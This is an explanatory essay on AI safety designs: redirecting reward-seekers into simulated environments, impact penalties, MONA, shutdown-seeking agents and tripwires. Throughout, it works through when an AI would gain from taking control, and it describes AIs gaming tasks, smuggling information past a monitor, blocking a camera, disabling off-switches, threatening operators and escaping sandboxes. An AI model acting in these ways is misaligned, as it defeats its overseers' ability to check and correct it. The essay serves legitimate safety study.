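The fourth premise of the redirection argument is that the first three stay true as developers retrain the AI and it grows more capable. Even a careful test in a sealed office would show only how one version of a model behaves. Its developers will keep changing it, mostly to get more work out of it, while other developers build rival models without a garden to tend.

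### Lost effort and hedonic adaptation

An AI absorbed in a simulated garden does no work, so its developers have a commercial reason to train the absorption away. Researchers studying curiosity in AI did much the same when their agents stopped to watch a television. A developer might instead let the AI into the garden only after it finishes a task. Suppose the AI spends one step in five in the garden and places no value on the other four. Its average reward is then 0.2 per step, the same as for the AI without a simulation in the earlier table, and the patient AI's break-even probability falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Rewarding results with garden time also gives the AI a reason to fake any results that its developers can't check.

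Satiation is less disruptive, since the AI gets its reward while doing ordinary work. Redwood Research still thinks satiation is somewhat likely to make a model noticeably less useful by default. Commenters on its draft disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some couldn't see why the model would become less useful at all, and others thought it almost certain.

In theory, a tiny bonus is enough to motivate good work, because an AI that cares only about its score will work as hard for the last hundredth of a point as for the whole point. But a real model probably has other drives, such as finishing quickly. Suppose its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Another attempt would raise its chance of success by 30 percentage points, and it dislikes the extra effort as much as losing 0.01 of its score. If success is worth a full point, trying again raises its expected score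 by 0.3. If the developers guarantee it 0.99 and offer a bonus of 0.01 for success, trying again adds only 0.003, which is less than 0.01, so it stops. Redwood Research adds that training may have tuned a model's drives to work well together, so that satisfying one leaves the others out of balance.

It also suggests that satiation would reduce usefulness most in cases where it adds little safety anyway. A model that tries less hard once its score is nearly guaranteed isn't pursuing the score ruthlessly, so it may be unlikely to seize control for the sake of the score. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model might ignore a bonus of 0.01 points and still go to great lengths to avoid losing the other 0.99.

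A small amount of further training could probably restore the lost effort, because the model already has the necessary skills. But to make the model work hard for the bonus, developers have to train it to care about the little it still lacks. Cheap payments might then no longer satisfy it, or it might care much less about losing them. Redwood Research calls this danger "hedonic adaptation", the psychological term for people getting used to good fortune. Suppose the payment originally makes getting caught 50 times as bad for the model as a successful takeover would be good. The model then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. If the training reduces that ratio from 50 to five, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

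Developers could repeat the preference experiment after training and adjust what they offer the model. This would help if the model now wanted something different that was still easy to provide, but not if nothing easy to provide could satisfy it any longer. Redwood Research suspects there may be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard. It has no experiment to show this, but repeating the preference experiment would show whether a model takes more to satisfy after each round of training.

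### Better work on tasks that are hard to check

Satiation might also make a model more useful. A model that wants a high score puts its effort into whatever the grader will notice. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the result "Potemkin work" and expects it to do the most harm in safety research, where a poor result can look convincing for years. If a model mainly wanted to help once its desire for a good score was satisfied, developers could drop the bonus, and the quality of the model's work would no longer depend on their ability to check it.

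Some recent observations fit this account. In November 2026, Redwood Research reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to game tasks because doing so raises their score. It also noted OpenAI's disclosure that a newer model, Astra, consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities. Score-seeking could explain the gap, but so could a lack of training feedback on hard-to-grade work, which would leave a model bad at such work even when it tries.

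Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving a model a desire for high scores. During training, this desire would absorb the effects of faulty grading, as a spillway carries excess water past a dam. In deployment, the developers would always give the maximum score. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes a first test in which researchers told a model that its score was 1 whatever it did. The model gamed its tasks less, even though its training had reinforced gaming. The researchers compared this with *inoculation prompting*, telling a model during training that gaming is acceptable, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. According to *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompting gives only modest protection, varies a lot between runs and somewhat reduces performance.

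The spillway result is encouraging, but it concerns a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into the model, and a model that games less doesn't necessarily do better research. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety used standard tests, which are easy to grade, to check that euphorics don't hurt capabilities. The contrary case also applies only to an AI that is satisfied while it works, not to one that has to be away from its work to be satisfied.

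### Selection among AIs and developers

Even if one AI's preference survives its training, other AIs may never have had it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. Developers build many different systems, copy features from the successful ones and run more copies of those that people want.

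Tomasik writes that if a drug is common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution will eventually favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding. He also passes on a friend's suggestion that junk food, films and video games have moved human society some way towards wireheading. This would put people at a disadvantage against a species without such tastes.

Selection can leave most computing power with the few AIs that keep seeking more. Suppose there are 1,000 AIs with equal computing power. 999 are content with their simulated environments and never expand, but one doubles its computing power every month. After ten months, it has more than all the others combined. If only one AI in a million were an exception, this would take twenty months. Resistance and chip shortages would slow real growth, but the example shows that making redirection a thousand times more reliable might only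 double the time this takes.

The exceptions can spread without stealing anything. Customers will prefer a system that works all day to one that spends part of the day in a simulation, so the first system's developer will earn more and run more copies. Satiated AIs would be at a smaller disadvantage, since their developers would lose only the payments and perhaps some of the AIs' effort.

This argument has much less force for a single well-controlled system. If one developer with no rivals runs one model and decides how many copies exist, the copies have identical weights and can't multiply by themselves, so a contented AI doesn't have to outcompete anyone. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AIs, accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggles on which selection depends. Redirection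 might therefore protect people from the AI it is applied to, but it can't protect them from AIs run by other developers.

A lone developer would still choose between successive versions of its model. If it keeps the versions that work hardest, it will unintentionally select against absorption. It could also select against honesty. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers tests that offer an AI compensation for revealing dangerous motives. If developers then withdraw every AI that reveals such motives, the AIs left in use will include those that didn't believe the offer and those that want to stay in use. Satisfying an AI that wants to stay in use for the developer's most important work requires relatively large concessions.

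### Short-term wants that become long-term ones

Copies with identical weights can still differ because of what they read. AI agents increasingly keep notes, share code and send one another messages, so a goal that arises in one copy can reach others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* focuses mainly on the risk that long-term goals have an advantage in this process. A copy with the goal of having power next year has a reason to recruit later copies, unlike one whose only goal is a high score today.

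Such a goal could be too rare for developers to find before deployment. If one task in 100,000 led a copy to adopt a long-term goal, a test of 1,000 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of producing no cases, but a million tasks in deployment would produce about ten.

Redwood Research suggests several ways in which a short-term want could change. A very ambitious task might prompt a copy to make ambitious plans. A copy that hides a mistake may then have to hide the cover-up, and so come to care more and more about what people find out later. A reward-seeker might also notice that nobody is scoring it any more and have to work out what it wants instead, with results that would be hard to predict.

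A simpler kind of change is *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one setting, the model had to pursue a temporary goal, such as profit, before returning to its main goal, such as lower emissions. This was an early check for *intrinsification*, in which an AI adopts an instrumental goal like making money as a permanent one. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, but the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the most difficult setting.

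In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the work with newer models. News stories and emails urged the models to abandon their goal of making a profit. Over 30 steps, all except the older GPT-4o-mini resisted almost completely. But after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, many of the newer models also drifted when they took over its portfolio and could see its earlier messages. In another test, GPT-4o-mini pursued lower emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps, then carried on for ten steps after it should have switched to profit. Most of the models that took over recognised the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but kept the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. This looks more like a careless failure to sell the old shares than a new desire, though it shows how an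 old goal can keep shaping an agent's behaviour.

*Drift No More?* (2025) compared models in long conversations with a reference model that kept to the user's goal. It found evidence that drift can stop growing and settle at a stable level, and that reminders reduce this level. For redirection, even a low stable level might be too high, since a very slight concern for later steps was enough to make escape attractive to the AI with the 20-step horizon.

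*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that later AI agents sometimes carried on harmful goals from earlier agents, in some cases after 100 sessions of unrelated work, though the researchers had induced the original misalignment themselves.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites a case from outside the laboratory, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. The trait began as a fluke and spread through posts that the model could read, but it was a persona rather than a plan. None of these cases shows a model's own preference for reward developing into a preference for lasting power.

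Redwood Research considers the spread of misaligned values during deployment the most likely way for AIs to become consistently hostile in the near future. But it thinks this is quite unlikely for current models, which are unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. Developers can also delete an AI's memories and restore its original state, which is a strong remedy. An AI that started each day in a fresh garden with no notes would have little opportunity to drift. But memory makes an AI more useful, so developers will be reluctant to do without it.

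### Parts of a system that want different things

Greater capability could cause a similar problem inside a single AI if some of its parts improve faster than others. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong imagines an AI with separate modules for suggesting plans, predicting their results, rating those results by the AI's values, and picking the plan with the highest rating. The AI as a whole cares about the outside world and has no wish to wirehead. But if the module that picks plans became very good at anticipating the ratings, it might choose plans that made the rating module give higher ratings later, or even plans that rewired it. The picking module would then have a reason to protect the altered rating module.

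Armstrong adds that the predicting module might steer the AI towards acquiring more hardware to improve its predictions. An AI could therefore be content with its simulated environment while one of its modules still had a use for more computers.

Commenters on the post questioned whether this would happen. Developers would presumably train the picking module to make a good choice now, which would give it no incentive to influence future ratings. A plan to acquire hardware would also still need a high rating from the module that applies the AI's values. These objections are convincing if each module learns exactly the job its developers intended, but the earlier experiments on reward and motives give reason to doubt that it would. Armstrong's case is a thought experiment about a design whose parts are unusually well separated. It may fit a company's team of separate planning, coding and grading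 agents better than a single language model.

### When success becomes almost certain

Even if none of this happens and an AI keeps exactly the preferences its developers gave it, it will have more reason to take control as its chance of success rises. If the first model in a series has a 50 per cent chance of taking control and each new generation halves the chance of failure, the chances of success are 50, 75, 87.5, 93.8, 96.9 and 98.4 per cent. The satiated AI from the earlier example, with 90 per cent trust in its developers, had a break-even probability of about 89 per cent, which the fourth generation passes. If the developers raised its trust to 99 per cent, the break-even probability would be 98 per cent, which the sixth generation passes. A break-even probability of 99.9 per cent would last until the tenth. Halving the gap between the break-even probability and 100 per cent delays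 the point at which the AI has reason to take control by only one generation.

The AI's chance of success might have to stop rising for the preference to still hold. This could happen because the chance depends on the AI's strength relative to whatever opposes it. If defences improve as fast as the AI does, its chance could level off at 80 per cent, and a break-even probability of 89 per cent would be enough to maintain the preference. Developers can also give AIs many small tasks instead of a few large ones, so that each copy has little time or access to attempt anything ambitious. Redwood Research expects this to make the AIs less efficient, as bureaucracy does to human organisations.

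Alternatively, the AI would have to gain nothing by taking control, which would put the break-even probability at 1 or higher. It would need to have everything it wants and be certain of keeping it. Redwood Research argues that a very capable AI would have good reason to doubt that it could keep what it has, since the people it depends on are unpredictable and may be busy building more powerful systems. If its trust fell from 90 to 70 per cent while its abilities grew, its break-even probability would fall from 89 to 69 per cent, and a weaker model's chance of success could exceed that.

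A short horizon can also put the break-even probability above 1. For the AI with the 20-step horizon, an attempt that meant losing two steps of reward wasn't worth making even if it was certain to succeed. But a more capable AI would also be faster. If the attempt took only one step, it would become worthwhile at about a 96 per cent chance of success.

These conditions would have to hold for everything the AI wants. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that a person who needs only so much oxygen but always wants to improve the world has insatiable preferences overall. The same is true of an AI with many modest wants and one unlimited want. Suppose the garden is certain to supply 99.9 per cent of what an AI values, and the AI could get the rest only by controlling the outside world. If a failed attempt to take control would cost it everything, the AI will stay in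 the garden for the first nine generations in the series above and leave in the tenth.

The AI might also refuse to take control for a reason unrelated to its garden, much as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank however easy it was. If the AI did care about people in this way, that concern would be the main thing keeping them safe, and the garden would add little protection.

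## Other reward designs that limit resource acquisition

Redirection gives an AI a goal that requires few outside resources. Other designs target resource acquisition more directly. Developers can penalise an AI for gaining power, give it a reward that more resources can't increase, train it so that plans whose benefits come far in the future earn no reward, or make it want to switch itself off. Most of these designs don't require developers to find an activity that the AI prefers to everything else. But they still depend on training, and a reward doesn't determine what an AI comes to want.

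### Penalties on gained power

Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), asks whether developers who can't fully align an AI with human interests could still build one that has a limited impact on the world and doesn't seek power. His method, *attainable utility preservation*, makes an agent pay for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's new reward as

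new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = the sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing only the i-th auxiliary reward. The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers each of these values compared with doing nothing. Dividing by SCALE keeps the result from depending on the units of reward, and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

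Suppose the greenhouse AI can either water the tomatoes with a hose or steal a neighbouring company's servers to run a better irrigation system. The auxiliary goals are playing chess, designing bridges and sorting photographs. None of these is part of the AI's task, but the servers would help with all three.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Chess | Bridges | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
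| Water with a hose | 0.6 | 10 | 19 | 21 |
| Steal the servers | 1 | 30 | 45 | 25 |

Watering changes the attainable amounts by 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and stealing changes them by 20 + 25 + 5 = 50. SCALE is 50, so the scaled changes are 0.04 and 1. With λ = 0.67, watering is worth 0.6 − 0.67 × 0.04, or about 0.57, and stealing is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the AI waters the plants. If λ were below about 0.42, it would steal the servers. The penalty uses instrumental convergence, since gaining resources that help with most goals will change the attainable amounts for almost any small sample of goals.

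Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards, an agent that planned nine steps ahead got the best result in all five worlds, while an agent without the penalty did so in only two. In the crate test, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

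The off-switch test is the closest to resource acquisition, because staying on lets an agent pursue almost any goal. A version of the agent that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, since avoiding shutdown is a gain. A version that penalised both gains and losses, but learned by trial and error instead of planning ahead, also disabled it, because its penalty compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch makes 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 attainable. Doing nothing for one step leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down permanently if it never disabled the switch.

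Stolen resources raise the same difficulty. The greenhouse example assumes the AI has only one chance to steal the servers. If it could steal them just as easily tomorrow, doing nothing today would leave the three goals worth 0.996 × 100 = 99.6 in total, compared with 100 if it stole them now. The penalty would almost disappear, and theft would be worth about 0.997. Planning nine steps ahead solved the off-switch test because the switch acted within two steps, but it wouldn't help much with servers that stay unguarded for a year. An agent could also leave its own abilities unchanged and build a helper to acquire resources for it.

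Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells that it had no reason to touch. In one of four tasks, the penalised agent caused 72 per cent fewer side effects than an ordinary agent and earned more reward. In a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 61 per cent fewer and earned 11 per cent more reward. In the other two tasks, it cut side effects by only a quarter in one, and by 37 per cent in the other while earning less reward. With a much stronger penalty, the agent stopped moving.

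A language model has no practical way to calculate how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced these calculations with scores from weaker models. The penalty is the total difference between the scores for a proposed action and the scores for a cautious alternative. They also adjust λ after every decision:

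next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the failure rate the operators will tolerate, η is a step size, and the loss is 1 if the chosen action proved harmful and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ settles when there are 19 harmless choices for every harmful one.

Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three patches of differing thoroughness for each of 300 real software problems. They told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough patches, and used ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score every patch. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 per cent of the problems but let through a flaw 55.0 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent target, the system let through a flaw 5.0 per cent of the time and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems, slightly more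 than the 12.0 per cent solved by always choosing the least thorough patch. In a text adventure game, a 15 per cent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and left the reward about the same.

This shows that weaker models can restrain a stronger one with a penalty of this general kind, but the scores measured suspicion and ethics instead of power. Overman and Bayati also say that their method, which controls an average over many decisions, isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An AI that seizes control once in 10,000 decisions would still easily meet a 5 per cent target.

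### An aversion to power

Power is still useful to an AI that is only penalized for acquiring it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests developing models that are intrinsically averse to seeking power, even when power would help them. A second model could also predict what kinds of power a task requires, and how much, before an agent starts it. For example, if this second model predicts that translating a contract will take one server for an hour, a request for forty servers is a reason to stop the agent.

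The aversion has to outweigh what the AI would gain from a takeover. The patient AI valued its garden at 91 if it stayed and at 909 after a successful takeover. Suppose its aversion to holding power subtracts 500 from the value of success, leaving 409. The chance of success it needs to break even would then rise from 10 to about 22 per cent. Only an aversion of at least 818 would deter an attempt that was certain to succeed. Redirection could lower this requirement. If the operators made the garden so safe that staying was worth 833, an aversion of 76 would be enough.

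Developers would also have to teach the AI what counts as power, and small errors could have serious consequences. An AI that disliked *holding* power might hand any servers it controlled to a copy of itself. If it disliked anybody having more power than necessary, it might try to take power away from people. Not every developer would want such a model, either. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* notes that some people will have an incentive to build systems that acquire power, because they are more useful.

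### Rewards that stop at "enough"

A developer could instead limit how much reward an AI can gain through power. Under a yes-no reward, the AI gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, which removes the appeal of unlikely gambles for huge rewards. An AI with unlimited reward would give up a certain reward of 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁶, because the gamble has an expected value of ten million. For an AI with a yes-no reward, the same gamble is worth only one billionth, because the most it can win is 1.

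But such an AI still has a reason to keep making sure of its reward, like Bostrom's paperclip checker. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call the resulting behaviour *entrenchment* and derive it from three assumptions: the AI maximises expected utility, never assigns zero probability to a possible event, and has the goal of reaching *at least* some target. Asking for an exact number removes the reason to make extra paperclips, but not the reason to keep counting them. A deadline, such as the end of the year, may work better, since nothing the AI does afterwards can change how many paperclips it made before then. However, Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI unsure of the date might keep going.

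Developers could also build an AI that accepts any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. It would have no need for a better plan, but it could still choose a plan that included taking over a steelworks, since this would also meet the threshold. Like satiation, a yes-no reward therefore works best when taking control is riskier than cooperating, which may not be true for a sufficiently capable AI.

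### Training that ignores later rewards

Stealing a password is usually worthless until the thief uses it. If training never rewarded an action for its later results, it would give an AI no reason to build up resources for future steps. Such an AI might also be useless, because most work involves planning ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to solve this by having an overseer do the looking ahead. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Compare what the two kinds of training maximise at each step:

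ordinary training: reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

MONA: reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve the AI's prospects on the task. Suppose an AI that earns money online can either create fake email accounts or write a product description. Neither earns anything immediately, but on the next step the accounts would let it earn 10 by sending ransomware, while the description would bring in sales worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no approval, ordinary training assigns a value of 9 to the accounts and 1.8 to the description. Under MONA, an overseer who sees little use for the accounts might give them 0.1 and the description 0.8, so training reinforces the description even if the overseer doesn't guess that the accounts are for ransomware.

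Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent under ordinary training also has an incentive to control later states and rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* had already described Cohen's boxed myopic design as the first known learning algorithm to become, in the limit, indifferent to power in the outside world. Unlike MONA, that design depends on a sealed room.

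In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests and again for each test the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its reward rose, but it did poorly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

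In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from the rewritten version alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing identical finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

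One experiment tested for tampering in a toy grid world. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera's view so that they could push in both boxes and collect two rewards, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

MONA depends on approval that comes from judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the result, the model went back to smuggling. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as copying the expected answers into the code. It doesn't remove a wish for power that an AI acquired elsewhere, because it only stops this stage of training from rewarding long plans. It also keeps an AI from learning good plans whose value its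 overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues think the method is probably unnecessary for current systems, and propose it for later ones whose plans people can't follow.

MONA could be useful alongside redirection. A model that has never gained anything by preparing for later steps may be less inclined to protect its garden in advance. But the experiments in language-model settings lasted only two steps, so they provide little evidence about how an AI with a year to prepare would behave.

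### An AI that wants to be switched off

Developers could also make sure that an AI stops as soon as it becomes dangerous. The *shutdown problem* is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Even an agent that is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will start to prefer one of them if it is slightly improved. According to the paper, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the button.

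Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the AI's only final goal, rather than making the AI indifferent to shutdown. Its environment prevents it from shutting itself down, and its operators offer to shut it down once it has done some useful work. They might, for example, keep the off-button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI then has to work unless it learns to hack the lock, in which case it will open the safe and switch itself off.

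Shutting itself down is an easier goal to specify for an AI than human welfare. In training, developers could reward the AI for pressing a shutdown button. They could also penalize every step it stays on. If the reward is −1 per step while on and 0 while off, an AI with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 values staying on forever at −1,000 and shutting down at 0. The goal also avoids some entrenchment, since an AI that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded.

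*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a version with two sandboxes, one inside the other, and the off-button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, and the inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. For instance, if developers fear that the AI will gain free access to the internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down when it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can let the AI out of the inner sandbox when it solves puzzles about other people's beliefs. The AI is trying to set off these tripwires, whereas other tripwires have to catch an AI that is trying to avoid them. Like Goldstein and Robinson's paper, Conitzer's is a conceptual proposal, so the design has much less evidence behind it than MONA.

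#### Misbehaving to get shut down

An AI rewarded for being shut down may achieve this fastest by threatening its operators. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 and the AI's discount factor is 0.99. Shutdown is then worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, if the AI must first work for 100 steps, but about 0.95 if threats get the operators to shut it down within five. As in Thompson's model, discounting future reward makes the AI more dangerous.

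Goldstein and Robinson reply that operators can respond with a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't speed up the process. A threat that led to 200 steps of slow shutdown would be worth only 0.13 to the AI, so it would do better by working. They also argue that each such failure ends with the AI off, so its developers can improve the environment and try again. This reply works well for annoying or frightening behaviour but poorly for an AI whose first move does serious harm. Operators facing a real attack may also not dare to leave the AI running, even slowly.

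#### Staying off

An AI that wants to be off permanently may try to prevent anyone from restarting it. It could delete its backups before pressing the shutdown button, or attack the people who have copies. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that identified with all its copies might even try to destroy the world to keep them all off. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off. On balance, Goldstein and Robinson expect an AI that wants permanent shutdown to have less reason to entrench itself than one that wants temporary shutdown. They note that preparing to disempower people would risk provoking resistance, so the AI would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown immediately.

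The AI could be right to fear a restart. Conitzer worries that developers whose AI keeps shutting itself down will keep restarting it and strengthening the inner sandbox until it has dangerous abilities and cannot easily reach the shutdown button. People might also come to depend on an AI before it suddenly discovers how to shut itself down.

Training could also teach the AI the wrong goal. An AI that learned to care about pressing the shutdown button might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it without shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake, where an agent learns to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. Such an agent might stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

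Even if the design worked, developers would give up some usefulness for safety, which Goldstein and Robinson call a safety tax. They suggest reducing this tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then deploying AIs with other goals, though the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the tax is worth accepting before researchers understand why AI systems resist shutdown and how much.

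### An internal reward as a tripwire

A variant of this design replaces the off-button with an easy internal reward. The developers store a program that gives the AI maximal reward behind a barrier that is easier to break than those between the AI and the outside world. An AI that starts to break out reaches the reward first and, if the design works, stops there. This tripwire differs from redirection, which offers the AI such a reward from the beginning so that it has no incentive to leave. Because the tripwire's reward is initially out of reach, the AI goes on working until it is able to misbehave.

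The tripwire's weakness is that an AI collecting its reward is still running, so it has the same reasons to acquire resources as a satisfied AI. It can also predict that its operators will notice the break-in and switch it off. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and the operators have a 10 per cent chance of switching the AI off at each step. The patient AI with γ = 0.999 values this at about 9.9. If it escaped first and made the reward safe, it would get 909. It would therefore do better to ignore the tripwire and try to escape if its chance of success were above about 1 per cent. For the impatient AI with γ = 0.9, taking the tripwire's reward is worth 5.3 and a safe reward about 10, so its break-even probability is about 53 per cent. The tripwire would catch impatient AIs much more reliably than patient ones, which are more dangerous.

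Developers could fix this by capping the total reward and giving it all in a single step, so that the AI would lose nothing when the operators switched it off afterward. If the AI also shut down automatically on receiving the reward, it would have no time to check that the reward was genuine, but it would have to accept in advance that it would be.

### What each design requires

| Design | What the AI must want | Cost in usefulness | Where it fails |
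|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Its internal environment more than anything outside | Time away from work | The AI protects its environment |
| Attainable utility preservation | Reward, minus a penalty for changing its own abilities | Excessive caution, or no action at all | Opportunities that stay open, and helpers that acquire resources |
| Power aversion | To avoid power more than it wants what power would bring | Reluctance to do tasks that need resources | A wrong idea of what counts as power |
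| Yes-no reward | One outcome, and nothing beyond it | Little, if "enough" is enough for the task | Endless attempts to be more certain |
| MONA | Reward and approval for the present step | No plans that the overseer fails to appreciate | Single-step cheating, manipulation of the overseer, and goals from earlier training |
| Shutdown-seeking | To be off | Shutdown as soon as the AI can manage it | Misbehaviour to provoke shutdown, and efforts to prevent a restart |
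| Internal reward as a tripwire | The stored reward more than escape | Little until the AI breaks in | A patient AI escapes first to make the reward safe |
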